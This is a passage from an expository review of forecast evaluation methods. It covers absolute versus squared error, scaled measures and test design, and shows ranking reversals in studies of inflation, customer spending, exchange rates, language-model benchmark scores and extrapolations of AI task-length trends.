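Cubadda, Margaritella and Prifti (2026), in *Broken Adaptive Ridge in High-Dimensional Vector Autoregressions*, report a ranking of methods that changes with the horizon. They forecast US consumer-price inflation from its own past and more than 100 other monthly series, fitting a separate direct model at each horizon. Their method, BAR, sets weak coefficients to exactly zero and leaves strong ones almost unchanged. The four other methods also set some coefficients to zero, but use different penalties.

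The main analysis uses a rolling window, and an appendix repeats it with an expanding one. For 1990 to 2019, the expanding-window RMSFEs, as a ratio to that of a simple model using only the last value of inflation, were:

| Method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAR | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.37 |
| Adaptive lasso, starting from ridge | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
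| Adaptive lasso, starting from lasso | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| SCAD | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Lasso | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

BAR is the best method at one month and by far the worst at twelve. Averaged over the four horizons, its ratio is 1.04, against about 0.95 for the others. A study that reported only the average would rank BAR last, behind even the benchmark, and would hide its advantage at one month.

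Cubadda and colleagues suggest that a few strong signals drive inflation in the short run, while the information about later inflation is spread over many weak signals, which BAR discards. The ratio of 1.37 is weaker evidence of a general problem at twelve months than it appears. BAR's MAFE ratio at that horizon is only 1.07, so a few very large errors probably account for most of the gap. In the rolling-window analysis, BAR's twelve-month forecasts got much worse in 2009, just after the financial crisis, while its one-month forecasts improved.

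The choice of window also affects the difference between horizons. With the rolling window, BAR's ratio was 0.86 at one month and 1.02 at twelve, where its rivals' was 1.01. BAR won at one month under both windows, but at twelve months it nearly tied its rivals under the rolling window and lost heavily under the expanding one. Cubadda and colleagues nevertheless describe the two windows as leading to identical conclusions for this period. An evaluator who switched to a rolling window to use a joint test would have removed most of the difference between horizons before testing for it.

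## Absolute or squared error

BAR's twelve-month inflation forecasts were much further behind the benchmark by RMSFE than by MAFE. Gaps like this arise because squaring gives large errors more weight. An error of 10 counts five times as much as an error of 2 in MAFE, and 25 times as much in MSFE.

The ten-observation example splits for the same reason. These are the one-step errors, added up over the holdout:

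| Targets | Naive, absolute | Drift, absolute | Naive, squared | Drift, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations 7 to 9 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Observation 10 | 8 | 10 | 64 | 100 |
| Total | 14 | 10 | 76 | 100 |

All of drift's MSFE comes from one error of 10. The naive forecast's absolute error on that target is only 2 smaller, and its absolute errors on the three ordinary targets add up to 6, so drift does better on absolute error. The naive forecast's squared error on that target is 36 smaller, and its squared errors on the ordinary targets add up to only 12, so the naive forecast does better on squared error. Raising the errors to a power of about 1.5 would make the two methods tie.

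### Medians and means

Absolute and squared errors can also disagree when there are no outliers and the forecaster knows every probability exactly. Suppose that a shop sells none of a spare part on 60% of days and 10 on the other 40%. A forecast of x, between 0 and 10, has these expected errors:

$$\mathrm{MAFE}=0.6x+0.4(10-x)=4+0.2x,\qquad \mathrm{MSFE}=0.6x^2+0.4(10-x)^2=24+(x-4)^2.$$

| Forecast | MAFE | MSFE |
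|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 4.0 | 40 |
| 4 (the mean) | 4.8 | 24 |

Raising the forecast by one unit moves it further from the outcome on 60% of days and closer on 40%, so MAFE is lowest at 0. In general, the median of the possible outcomes minimizes the expected absolute error and the mean minimizes the expected squared error. More data would not settle the disagreement, because the two measures have different best forecasts. If the outcomes are symmetric, the mean and the median are equal and this source of disagreement disappears.

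Choosing a method by its MAFE therefore means choosing the one whose forecasts are closest to the median. R-bloggers' *Are you sure you're precise?* (2019) points out that for products that sell only now and then, a forecast of zero will always be among the most accurate by MAFE. A shop that used this forecast to order stock would never reorder those products.

### Naming the target in advance

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. Each value was the square of a normally distributed variable whose variance changed from day to day. One forecaster knew the true variance and always forecast the mean. Two others ignored the data, and each gave the same number every day.

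| Forecaster | MSFE | MAFE |
|---|---|---|
| True mean | 5.07 | 0.97 |
| Always 5 | 22.73 | 4.35 |
| Always 0.05 | 7.61 | 0.96 |

The forecaster who always gave 0.05 had the lowest MAFE. The expert forecast the mean, which was too high to minimize absolute error because the median of such a variable is only 0.455 times its mean. When Gneiting had the expert forecast the median instead, the expert's MAFE fell to 0.86.

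Gneiting concludes that asking for "some" forecast and scoring it by "some" measure is not meaningful. The evaluator should either announce the measure beforehand or name the target, such as the mean, and then use a measure that is consistent for it. A measure is consistent for a target if forecasting that target gives the lowest expected error, whatever the probability distribution of the outcome. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. Gneiting accepts reporting several measures if all of them are consistent for the same target. The US Census Bureau planned to judge its population estimates against the 2010 census by both RMSE and average percentage error, but he points out that no estimation method could minimize both.

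Kolassa (2020) made the same case in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, a commentary on the M4 forecasting competition. A forecaster who has probabilities for all possible outcomes should normally submit a different number for each measure.

Forecasters often aren't told which number to give. The Livingston survey asks economists for their forecast of inflation. The Survey of Professional Forecasters asks what they "expect". Statisticians would read that as a request for the mean, but a respondent might not.

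*Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) gives another reason to fix the measure before looking at the data. Someone who chooses it afterwards can pick the one that ranks a favourite method first.

### Outliers and comparisons across many series

Other forecasters worry less about the target than about whether a ranking from one set of series will hold for another. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error measures for generalizing about forecasting methods*, tested error measures on 191 annual and quarterly economic series. They found RMSE too unreliable for comparing methods across series, because a few series with large errors could decide the result. They preferred to divide each absolute error by the naive forecast's error for the same target, then take the median or geometric mean of these ratios. Fildes (1992) also favoured a geometric mean. If an unusual event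 multiplies every method's error by the same factor, the factor cancels when the evaluator compares the methods' geometric means.

These measures can give large errors too little weight. In the running example, the ratios of drift's one-step errors to the naive forecast's are 0, 0, 0 and 1.25. Their median is 0, and so is their geometric mean, because a single exact forecast makes the product zero. Armstrong and Collopy limit extreme ratios for this reason, but a method with several near-perfect forecasts will still score very well no matter how large its other errors are.

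Businesses most often compare series by percentage errors, which divide each error by the outcome. In a 2007 survey that Gneiting cites, 44% of respondents used percentage errors, 36% absolute errors and 9% squared errors. Percentage errors are infinite when the outcome is zero, as on most days in the spare-part example, and they favour forecasts that are too low. In Gneiting's simulation, the best forecast by this measure was any tiny positive number.

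Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, found that the measures in common use, including those of the M-Competition, could all be infinite or undefined in ordinary situations. They proposed dividing the errors by the average absolute error of one-step naive forecasts within the estimation data. The result is the mean absolute scaled error:

$$\mathrm{MASE}(h)=\frac{\mathrm{MAFE}(h)}{\frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{t=2}^{R}|y_t-y_{t-1}|}.$$

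The denominator is zero only if the series never changes in the first window. In the running example, every change in that window is 2, so the one-step MASE is 3.5/2 = 1.75 for the naive forecast and 2.5/2 = 1.25 for drift. Drift beats the naive forecast even though its MASE is above 1, which people often read as "worse than the naive forecast". Both scores are above 1 because the series changes less in the first window than in the holdout.

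Scaling can't change the order of two methods on a single series, because both have the same denominator. It matters when the evaluator averages over series. Suppose that a second series usually changes by 200 at each step, and that the naive forecast's MAFE on it is 250 and drift's is 270:

| | Naive | Drift | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average MAFE over both series | 126.75 | 136.25 | Naive |
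| Average MASE over both series | 1.5 | 1.3 | Drift |

The unscaled average depends almost entirely on the larger series. Squared errors can be scaled in the same way, as Zanotti did for the Walmart data, so wanting to compare across series is not in itself a reason to prefer absolute errors.

Resistance to outliers is a better reason to prefer MAFE. Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate the typical size of a method's errors, and the errors are independent. If they are normally distributed, MAFE needs about 14% more forecasts than RMSFE to be equally precise. But if one error in a hundred comes from a normal distribution three times as wide, RMSFE needs about 44% more than MAFE. Most economic and sales series produce such errors.

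### The case for squared error

Squared error remains the usual choice in economics. Gneiting counted nine papers with tables or figures of forecast accuracy in the 2008 volume of the *Journal of Business and Economic Statistics*, of which eight used squared error and two used absolute error.

One defence of squared error is that large errors can do disproportionate harm. If an electricity grid can cover a small shortfall from reserves but a large one causes a blackout, an error of 10 may well be more than five times as bad as an error of 2. Drift's single large miss should then outweigh its three perfect forecasts. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* recommends that the measure reflect how bad each error is for the decision-maker, wherever this is known.

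Costs can equally be a reason not to use squared error. If demand is 0 on 60% of days and 10 on the rest, and each unsold spare part costs the shop 1 and each missed sale costs c, the expected daily cost of stocking x parts is 0.6x + 0.4c(10 − x). This is lowest at x = 0 if c is below 1.5 and at x = 10 if c is above it. When c is exactly 1.5, every quantity from 0 to 10 costs the same, so stocking 4 parts, the number that minimizes MSFE as a forecast, is never the single best decision.

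The mean is more useful when someone has to add forecasts up. If a warehouse supplies 100 such shops, the forecasts of 0 add up to 0 and the forecasts of 4 add up to 400, which is the average total demand. Kolassa develops this point in *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), a commentary on forecasts that must add up from single products to a whole chain. His example has two products whose demand is skewed, with a mean of 2 and a median of about 1.68:

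| Relationship between the products | Sum of the two medians | Median of total demand | Mean of total demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 3.36 | 3.67 | 4 |
| Tend to rise together | 3.36 | 3.42 | 4 |
| Tend to move in opposite directions | 3.36 | 3.83 | 4 |

In every case, the means add up but the medians do not. Kolassa concludes that anyone who needs forecasts to add up should score them by squared error, unless the outcomes are symmetrically distributed. Daily sales of single products in single shops, usually the bottom level of a forecasting hierarchy, are not symmetrically distributed.

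Squared error also has a statistical defence, because it matches least squares, which is the standard way to fit a regression and the most efficient when the noise is normal. Because of this match, estimation error drops out of West's variance when an evaluator compares the MSFE of two least-squares regressions. The Clark-West adjustment and Hansen and Timmermann's formula rely on the same match, and neither has a simple counterpart for absolute error.

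The drawback of the mean is that it may be a value that hardly ever occurs, like 4 in the spare-part example. Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho (2026), in *Expectations vs. Realities*, study how this gets worse at longer horizons. As the past explains less of the future, the forecasts with the lowest MSFE move closer to a constant, while the outcomes still vary as much as before. In one of their simulated systems, the share of the variance that the past couldn't explain rose from 5% at 20 steps to 87% at 200.

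Green and colleagues prove that, whenever some of the variance is unpredictable, no method that gives one number for each situation can have the lowest possible MSFE and also vary as much as the outcomes do. For the spare part, a forecaster could match the pattern of sales by forecasting 10 on a random 40% of days and 0 on the rest, but the MSFE would double from 24 to 48. On real data, a better match often requires a smaller increase in MSFE. Across nine benchmarks, accepting up to 5% more MSFE improved the match between the distributions of forecasts and outcomes by a median of 17%. They still advise keeping MSFE as the main criterion and using the match only to choose among methods with close to the lowest MSFE.

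### Fitting by one measure and scoring by the other

Because the measures have different targets, a method fitted to minimize one is at a disadvantage when scored by the other. Hewamalage and colleagues describe studies that rank methods by absolute error but train the new method on absolute error and all its rivals on squared error. In the spare-part example, the new method would then have an MAFE of 4.0 and a rival 4.8 even if both had learned the probabilities perfectly, a 20% gap due entirely to the training objective.

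The choice between absolute and squared error also applies to fitting the drift forecast. Its slope is the average past change, which is the least-squares estimate. Fitting by absolute error would give the median past change instead. Both are 2 throughout the holdout, so the errors there are the same either way. At origin 10, after the fall, the average is 8/9 but the median is still 2, so a drift forecast fitted by absolute error would behave exactly like the one with its slope frozen at 2. That forecast was perfect if growth resumed and 2 too high if growth had stopped.

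Some forecasters doubt that matching is worth the trouble. Fildes and Makridakis (1988), in *Forecasting and loss functions*, argued that it is impractical because people use any one forecast for many purposes. They also saw little evidence that it would change which methods did best, so they thought the results of forecasting competitions were safe. Their first argument still holds for a published inflation forecast. The second is weaker where outcomes are skewed, because the handicap from not matching can then be as large as the differences between good methods.

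Fitting a model by the measure used to score it can also make forecasts worse in a short series. When the noise is normal, the sample median has about 57% more variance than the average as an estimate of the centre, so forecasting with the average will usually give a lower MAFE as well as a lower MSFE. A reasonable precaution is to fit every candidate by the same measure or to score each by both MAFE and MSFE.

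### Different rankings for the same target

On Gneiting's advice, an evaluator who has named the mean as the target may use any measure that is consistent for it. There are infinitely many. They all have the form

$$L(y,\hat y)=\phi(y)-\phi(\hat y)-\phi'(\hat y)(y-\hat y),$$

where φ is any convex function, meaning one whose slope keeps increasing. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives the squared error. Choosing φ(x) = eˣ gives a measure that penalizes errors more when the values are high than when they are low, and the mean is still the best forecast.

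*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) shows that these measures are certain to agree on a ranking only if both models have the correct form, neither contains estimation error, and one forecaster knows everything the other knows. If any of these conditions fails, measures with the same target can rank different methods first.

One of his examples breaks only the last condition. Each outcome is the sum of three parts: a regular shock of +1 or −1 with equal probability, a crisis that subtracts 5 in 5% of periods, and normal noise with variance 1. One forecaster can see the regular shock coming and the other can see the crisis. Both use what they know perfectly. The expected errors work out as follows:

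| Measure | Sees the regular shock | Sees the crisis | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSFE | 2.19 | 2.00 | Crisis |
| Measure with φ(x) = eˣ | 1.22 | 1.47 | Regular shock |
| MAFE | 1.02 | 1.17 | Regular shock |

The formula shows why. When a forecast equals the expected outcome given what the forecaster knows, the last term averages zero. The expected error is then the average of φ(y) minus the average of φ(ŷ), so the forecaster with the larger average φ(ŷ) has the smaller expected error. Warnings of crises produce rare forecasts far below the usual level. Their squares are large, but eˣ is close to zero at such values, so the warnings add almost nothing to the average when φ(x) = eˣ. Announcing the measure doesn't help here either. If both forecasters switched to medians to be judged by absolute error, their MAFEs would be 1.01 and 1.17.

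Expanding-window comparisons nearly always break at least one of the conditions, because the evaluator estimates the parameters at every origin. Patton simulated data resembling US inflation or bond yields and compared the naive forecast with a correctly specified model that used the last five values, with coefficients estimated from 100 observations. The naive forecast had the lower MSFE, but the estimated model was better under measures that gave much more weight to errors at extreme values.

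Reversals also occur on real data, but they are small. Patton compared one-year-ahead forecasts of US inflation from professional forecasters and from a survey of consumers, over 136 quarters from 1982 to 2016. The professionals had a slightly lower MSFE, but the consumers did better under measures that gave enough weight to errors at extreme inflation rates. The Diebold-Mariano test found no significant difference under any measure, so the reversal could be due to chance. When he compared two individual professionals, the same one did better under every measure he tried.

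He concludes that the evaluator should announce the single measure that will decide the ranking, because naming the target isn't enough. The organizer of a survey or competition can do this. It is harder for someone publishing a record that many people will use, because the consequences of forecast errors differ among those users.

Those evaluators can instead ask whether one method is better under every reasonable measure. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) describes this property, called dominance, for measures that are consistent for the mean. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter* (Barendse and Patton, 2022) provides tests that cover a range of measures at once. *Robust Forecast Comparison* (Jin and colleagues, 2016) uses the entire distribution of the errors to test whether one method is better under every measure, or at least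 under every convex one. Absolute and squared error are both convex, so neither drift nor the naive forecast could pass either test in the running example. Users can see from such a result that the choice depends on how much errors of different sizes matter to them, which a single average would hide.

Patton's problem doesn't always arise. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) examines forecasts of shares that add up to one, such as the split of a budget. With three or more shares and one particular definition of their average, every consistent measure gives the same ranking.

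### Levels and changes

An evaluator who uses squared error still has to choose whether to score the level of a series or its change from one period to the next. Clements and Hendry (1993), in *On the limitations of comparing mean square forecast errors*, showed that this choice can alter MSFE rankings of forecasts more than one step ahead. The forecasts are the same in both cases, because a forecast of the level in each period implies a forecast of every change.

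Suppose a series is at 100 and then rises to 104 and 108. Method A forecast 101 and 105, and method B forecast 103 and 110.

| What the evaluator scores | A's squared error | B's squared error | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, one step ahead | 9 | 1 | B |
| Change in the first period | 9 | 1 | B |
| Level, two steps ahead | 9 | 4 | B |
| Change in the second period | 0 | 9 | A |

At one step the two scores always agree, because the forecaster already knows the value at the origin. At two steps, the error in the change is the two-step error minus the one-step error. A's two errors are equal, so they cancel, but B's have opposite signs, so subtracting one from the other gives a larger error. Absolute errors have the same problem.

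Clements and Hendry proposed a measure that avoids it. The evaluator collects the errors from one origin at horizons 1 to h in a vector e, and calculates

$$\mathrm{GFESM}=\left|\,E[ee']\,\right|,$$

the determinant of the matrix that holds the average squares and cross-products of the errors. (The letters stand for generalized forecast error second moment.) Switching from levels to changes multiplies e by a matrix whose determinant is 1, which leaves the result as it was.

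Armstrong and Fildes replied in 1995, in *On the selection of error measures for comparisons among forecasting methods*. They objected that Clements and Hendry had judged measures only by whether a ranking stays the same when the data are transformed, and had ignored other properties that matter in practice, such as reliability. They also thought that the simulations in the article had no obvious connection with real data, and that earlier studies had already shown squared error to be a poor basis for comparing methods across series.

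The determinant can also be zero when forecasts are wrong, as the running example shows. For horizons 1 and 2, using origins 6 to 8, it is 88.9 for the naive forecast, whether the evaluator uses levels or changes. It is 0 for drift because all three one-step errors are zero, so drift counts as perfect despite missing by 10 two steps ahead. With three horizons, only two origins are usable, so the determinant is zero for any method.

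A user who knows what the forecast is for doesn't need this protection. A pension fund needs the level of mortality and a central bank usually needs the change in prices, so each should score the quantity it needs. The warning matters most for published rankings that don't state whether they scored levels or changes.

### How often the measures disagree

Few studies examine how often the choice of error measure matters, and many report only one. *Grouped multivariate and functional time series forecasting* uses both MAFE and RMSFE to compare three ways of forecasting Japanese death rates by region and sex. It finds that forecasting the smallest groups and adding up the forecasts is best overall.

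Xue and colleagues compared the two error measures on a much larger scale in *QuitoBench*, with ten models and 18 settings that varied the amount of past data, the horizon and whether the model saw related series together. Within each setting, they ranked the models separately by absolute error and by squared error. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.69 to 0.95 and averaged 0.85, where 1 means an identical order.

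Over all the settings together, the correlation was 0.73. A network called CrossFormer came first by both measures and the same three models came last, but every place in between changed:

| Model | Type | Place by absolute error | Place by squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossFormer | Trained on the benchmark's data | 1 | 1 |
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 2 | 5 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained | 3 | 6 |
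| PatchTST | Trained on the benchmark's data | 4 | 2 |
| TiRex | Pretrained | 5 | 7 |
| iTransformer | Trained on the benchmark's data | 6 | 3 |
| TSMixer | Trained on the benchmark's data | 7 | 4 |

Xue and colleagues attribute the changes to the greater sensitivity of squared error to large misses. However, all three pretrained models drop and three of the trained networks rise, which could also result from a difference in the losses used for training. The rankings alone aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, the choice between Chronos-2 and PatchTST depends on which measure is used.

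Disagreement was much more common for individual series. The best model by absolute error was also the best by squared error in only 54% of the 23,220 combinations of series and setting. Agreement also depended on how predictable the series were. The correlation between the rankings by the two measures was 0.98 for predictable series with a strong trend and little seasonal pattern, but 0.44 for hard-to-predict series with both a strong trend and a strong seasonal pattern.

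These comparisons use each model's average rank, which limits the influence of extreme errors because even the worst forecast can only rank last. Averaging the squared errors instead changes the results again. Xue and colleagues sorted the series into eight groups by trend, seasonality and predictability. CrossFormer had the best average rank on squared error in all eight groups, but the lowest average squared error in only three. In the group with strong trends, little seasonality and low predictability, the models' average squared errors ran from 565 to 1,208, and TimesFM-2.5, which was sixth overall, had the lowest.

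## Cases in which the evaluation design changed the winner

In QuitoBench, switching from absolute to squared error changed the order of most of the models. Evaluators can also reverse a ranking by choosing to score the total of many series rather than each series separately, or vice versa, and they often don't state which they chose. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, measured this effect at their employer, Field Nation, which runs an online marketplace connecting businesses with independent technicians.

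### A baseline near the top and near the bottom

The data are the monthly spending of each business customer from January 2021 to July 2026. The company forecasts this spending by taking the figure for the same month of the previous year and adjusting it for recent growth. Islam and Mohammed compared this baseline with 24 others, including classical methods, models trained on all customers at once and six pretrained models. They forecast the next six months from each origin.

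| | Market total | Individual customers |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 1 | 1,887 |
| Origins | 22 | 8 |
| Error measure | Total absolute error as a share of total spending | RMSFE, scaled by a seasonal naive forecast |
| Baseline's place | 2nd of 19 | 23rd of 25 |
| Methods significantly better than the baseline | 0 | 19 |
| Baseline's place with the same 19 methods and 8 origins | 2nd | 17th |

The last row shows that differences in methods or origins don't explain the reversal. The error measure doesn't explain it either, because ranking the methods by their scaled RMSFE on the total moved the baseline up to first. Weighting customers by their spending only raised it from 23rd to 20th.

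The baseline copies a single past month, including whatever was unusual about that month. If a customer's spending were pure noise around a constant level, copying one month would give twice the MSFE of forecasting the true level, while averaging twelve months would give an MSFE only a twelfth higher. Adding up spending across thousands of customers cancels most of this noise. In a typical month the market total moved by 7% of its average level, compared with 32% for the median customer.

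Islam and Mohammed also sorted all 5,779 customers by size into equal groups and forecast each group's total. By average rank, the baseline came 5th of 19 with one group, 12th with five groups, 14th with 25, and 17th with 625 groups of about nine customers. Its rank with one group is uncertain, since different calculations put it first, second or fifth, but it falls in every version as the groups get smaller.

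The same procedure was then run on the M5 sales data, summed by month, with seven simple methods. A baseline of the same kind came first for the market total and last for the 30,490 individual series. When five pretrained models were added, the baseline fell to second of 12 for the total and was still last for the individual series. The pretrained models may have been trained on the M5 data, which would improve their scores but can't explain why the other simple methods also beat the baseline on the individual series.

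On Australian tourism data, whose individual series are already smooth, the baseline again fell from first to last of seven methods, but only one of the other six was significantly better than it. This supports the explanation that noise in the individual series causes the reversal. The full comparison of 25 methods still comes from one company's private data.

Changing the horizon mattered much less. When Islam and Mohammed forecast twelve months instead of six, the rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.98 and no method moved more than three places. However, each score averages over the whole forecast period, so half of the twelve-month score covers the same months ahead as the six-month score. An evaluator who scored only the twelfth month might see larger changes, as Cubadda and colleagues did with BAR.

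### What pooling more errors does to a test

Islam and Mohammed compared every method with the baseline in a Diebold-Mariano test. For the market total, they pooled 126 errors per method, and no method was significantly better than the baseline. For individual customers, they pooled 66,068 errors per method, and almost all the differences were significant, most with p-values below 0.0001.

The standard error in this test is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of errors. If the average gap between two methods and the spread of the differentials stayed the same, going from 126 to 66,068 independent errors would multiply the statistic by √(66,068/126), or about 23. A statistic of 0.2, which is far from significant, would become 4.6.

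The errors aren't independent, however, because one event can affect thousands of customers in the same month. To allow for this, Islam and Mohammed averaged the differentials over customers within each month and tested the 25 monthly averages. All 19 methods were still significantly better than the baseline, so the number of errors can't be the whole explanation. The baseline was much worse for individual customers, with a scaled RMSFE of 1.09 against 0.81 for the best method, and averaging over many customers made the gap easier to detect.

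They recommend also reporting how far apart the methods' average ranks are, relative to a critical difference. They say this critical difference doesn't depend on the number of series, but in their own figures it was 0.37 with 10,341 sets of forecasts and 0.92 with about a sixth as many. In a very large sample, the size of the gap in accuracy is more informative than either test.

### A scaling mistake that reversed a result

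For each customer, the company ranks the candidate methods by their scaled RMSFE at earlier origins and averages the forecasts of the best three. Islam and Mohammed replayed this rule to test whether it beat the baseline. In their first result, it did much worse, with an apparently overwhelming test statistic.

They had divided by the wrong number. Scaled RMSFE divides a method's RMSFE by the root mean squared error of the seasonal naive forecast. They had done this for the individual methods, but for the rule they divided by the naive forecast's mean absolute error, which is smaller unless all the errors are the same size. Suppose the naive errors are 1, 1, 1 and 9, so that the mean absolute error is 3 and the root mean squared error is 4.58:

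| | RMSFE | Divided by 4.58 | Divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.3 | 0.94 | not used |
| Selection rule | 4.0 | 0.87 | 1.33 |

The rule has the lower error, but comparing 1.33 with 0.94 makes it look far worse.

With the correct scaling, the rule scored 0.724 and the baseline 0.946. If the naive errors had been normally distributed, the mistake would have raised the rule's score only to about 0.91, still better than the baseline. Spiky spending makes the two denominators differ by more, so the mistake reversed the result, though the wrong score did not look impossible.

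Choosing the best single method for each customer with hindsight would have scored 0.540, so the rule closed 55% of the gap between the baseline and this ideal. Using DeepAR, the neural network that won overall, for every customer would have closed 52%, but nobody could have known it would win before the errors were calculated.

### Eighteen months of exchange rates

Agyekum, Agyemang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle*, forecast the number of Canadian dollars per US dollar one month ahead. They had 113 monthly averages from January 2017 to May 2026 and used the first 95 for the first fit, leaving a holdout of 18. They refitted five machine-learning models on an expanding window at every origin and compared them with the naive forecast, which economists call a random walk in this setting. They also included ETS, a form of exponential smoothing with a trend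 and a seasonal pattern.

| Method | MAFE | RMSFE | Reported Diebold-Mariano statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 0.0128 | 0.0158 | |
| Linear regression | 0.0175 | 0.0197 | 3.06 |
| Random forest | 0.0164 | 0.0202 | −2.49 |
| AdaBoost | 0.0191 | 0.0225 | −2.42 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.0179 | 0.0228 | −1.80 |
| XGBoost | 0.0195 | 0.0235 | −2.09 |
| ETS | 0.0259 | 0.0308 | −2.64 |

Agyekum and colleagues conclude that linear regression was the only model to beat the random walk significantly. That can't be right, because its RMSFE is 25% higher than the naive forecast's. They define the differential as the naive forecast's squared error minus the model's, so a positive statistic requires the model to have the lower RMSFE. If the only error is the sign of the statistic, linear regression was significantly worse than the naive forecast.

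With 18 forecasts, the test's 5% cut-off is 2.11. By that cut-off, linear regression, random forest, AdaBoost and ETS are significantly worse than the naive forecast, while the differences for XGBoost and gradient boosting are not significant. Linear regression has the strongest statistic even though its RMSFE is closest to the naive forecast's, because the test also depends on how much the gap varies between forecasts.

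It is unclear which model comes second, because random forest beats linear regression on MAFE but loses to it on RMSFE, and Agyekum and colleagues didn't test the models against one another. ETS's last place is also doubtful. They describe monthly refitting only for the machine-learning models, and the ETS forecasts follow a trend that drifts further from the outcomes over the 18 months. This suggests that all the ETS forecasts were made from a single origin, in which case ETS was forecasting up to 18 months ahead while the other models forecast one month ahead.

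The naive forecast repeats last month's average, but a forecaster at the end of the month also knows the latest daily rate. If the daily rate is a random walk, using the latest rate instead would roughly halve the MSFE for next month's average and make the naive forecast harder to beat.

### Predicting benchmark scores

Choosing a language model for future use is also a forecasting problem, because the questions people ask change over time. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) ran 19 open models and model variants on 12 sets of dated test questions, such as medical abstracts and patents. The models did not change over time. For each month, they predicted each model's score from its scores on questions from earlier months.

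The usual way to predict a model's score for the next month is to average all its past scores. Repeating the last month's score instead (the naive forecast) lowered the MAFE by 19.8%, from 0.0216 to 0.0174. But when Thomas and colleagues used the predictions to choose the model that would do best the next month, the naive forecast picked the right one less often than the historical average did.

The reason is that some errors are common to all the models. A month with harder questions lowers every score, which affects MAFE but not the order of the models. This invented example has two models:

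| | Model A | Model B | MAFE | Model chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score next month | 70 | 68 | | A |
| Forecast from the average of all past months | 75 | 73 | 5 | A |
| Forecast from last month's score | 69 | 70 | 1.5 | B |

The historical average is 5 points too high for both models but still ranks them correctly, while last month's scores are closer but rank them in the wrong order.

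Thomas and colleagues subtracted the average error across all 19 models for each dataset and month, which removed the error the models had in common. The naive forecast's improvement over the historical average then shrank from 19.8% to 3.3%. The pretrained model Chronos-2 kept 23.3% of its 38.2% improvement and also chose better than the historical average.

The length of the period mattered too. With yearly scores, the naive forecast improved both the MAFE and the choice of model. On one dataset of paper titles, the historical average chose the same Llama model in all 11 target years, although a Qwen model was better in ten of them. The best forecaster also changed with the data. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the naive forecast had the lowest monthly MAFE, slightly ahead of Chronos-2. Evaluators choosing among models should therefore score the choices as well as the forecasts.

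### The trend in AI task length

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures AI systems by their time horizon. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that a system completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, and people have extrapolated it years ahead.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four shapes of curve to the same results. Their goodness-of-fit scores are nearly equal, but the curves soon diverge. A straight line on the logarithmic scale (steady exponential growth) reaches a horizon of one month in September 2028 and 125 years in July 2032. A quadratic curve reaches those horizons in November 2027 and December 2029. A curve that levels off almost never reaches either. The scores come from cross-validation, so they measure how well a curve fills gaps in the record, which is easier than extending it.

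Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, reported a mean squared error of 27 for an S-shaped curve and 340 for METR's exponential. But they fitted the S-curve to the horizons, while METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so scoring both on the horizons favours the S-curve. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that all the fits are in-sample.

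Later data tested the S-curve from Ge and colleagues, which has its midpoint in June 2025. *tdko's shortform* gives METR's horizon as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released that April, and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August. An S-curve levels off at twice its height at the midpoint, so this one's ceiling must be between about three and four and a half hours. By March 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, well above that ceiling.

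Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with separate S-curves for basic ability and for reasoning, which stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. METR's plot ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026 (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*), so it has no measurements from the period when the two forecasts differ.

Even exponential forecasts depend on the estimation window. METR's original estimate, from data going back to 2019, was that the horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* gives four months for 2024–25 and three months for 2025 alone. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, the three rates imply these forecasts for Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later:

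| Data used | Doubling time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 7 months | 4 hours 8 minutes |
| 2024–25 | 4 months | 6 hours 27 minutes |
| 2025 only | 3 months | 9 hours 8 minutes |

The shortest window's forecast is closest to 11 hours 59 minutes. But when METR excluded the tasks it has made public, it got a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes, which is closest to the forecast from 2024–25. METR changed its set of tasks between the two measurements, so this is only a rough check with a single target.

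Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more thorough check that compares eight curves using an expanding window. For METR's series, the first window ends in January 2024. At each origin, Epoch AI fitted the curves to the logarithm of the time horizon and calculated the RMSFE on the next release and on all releases within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose in advance to treat six months as the main forecast horizon. The most accurate forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Several accelerating curves were nearly as accurate.

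However, the winning design uses hindsight. The first reasoning model in METR's data, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, so nobody forecasting in January could have known to draw a second line. The test also covers only twelve months, while the disputed dates are years away.

### A table for reporting sensitivity

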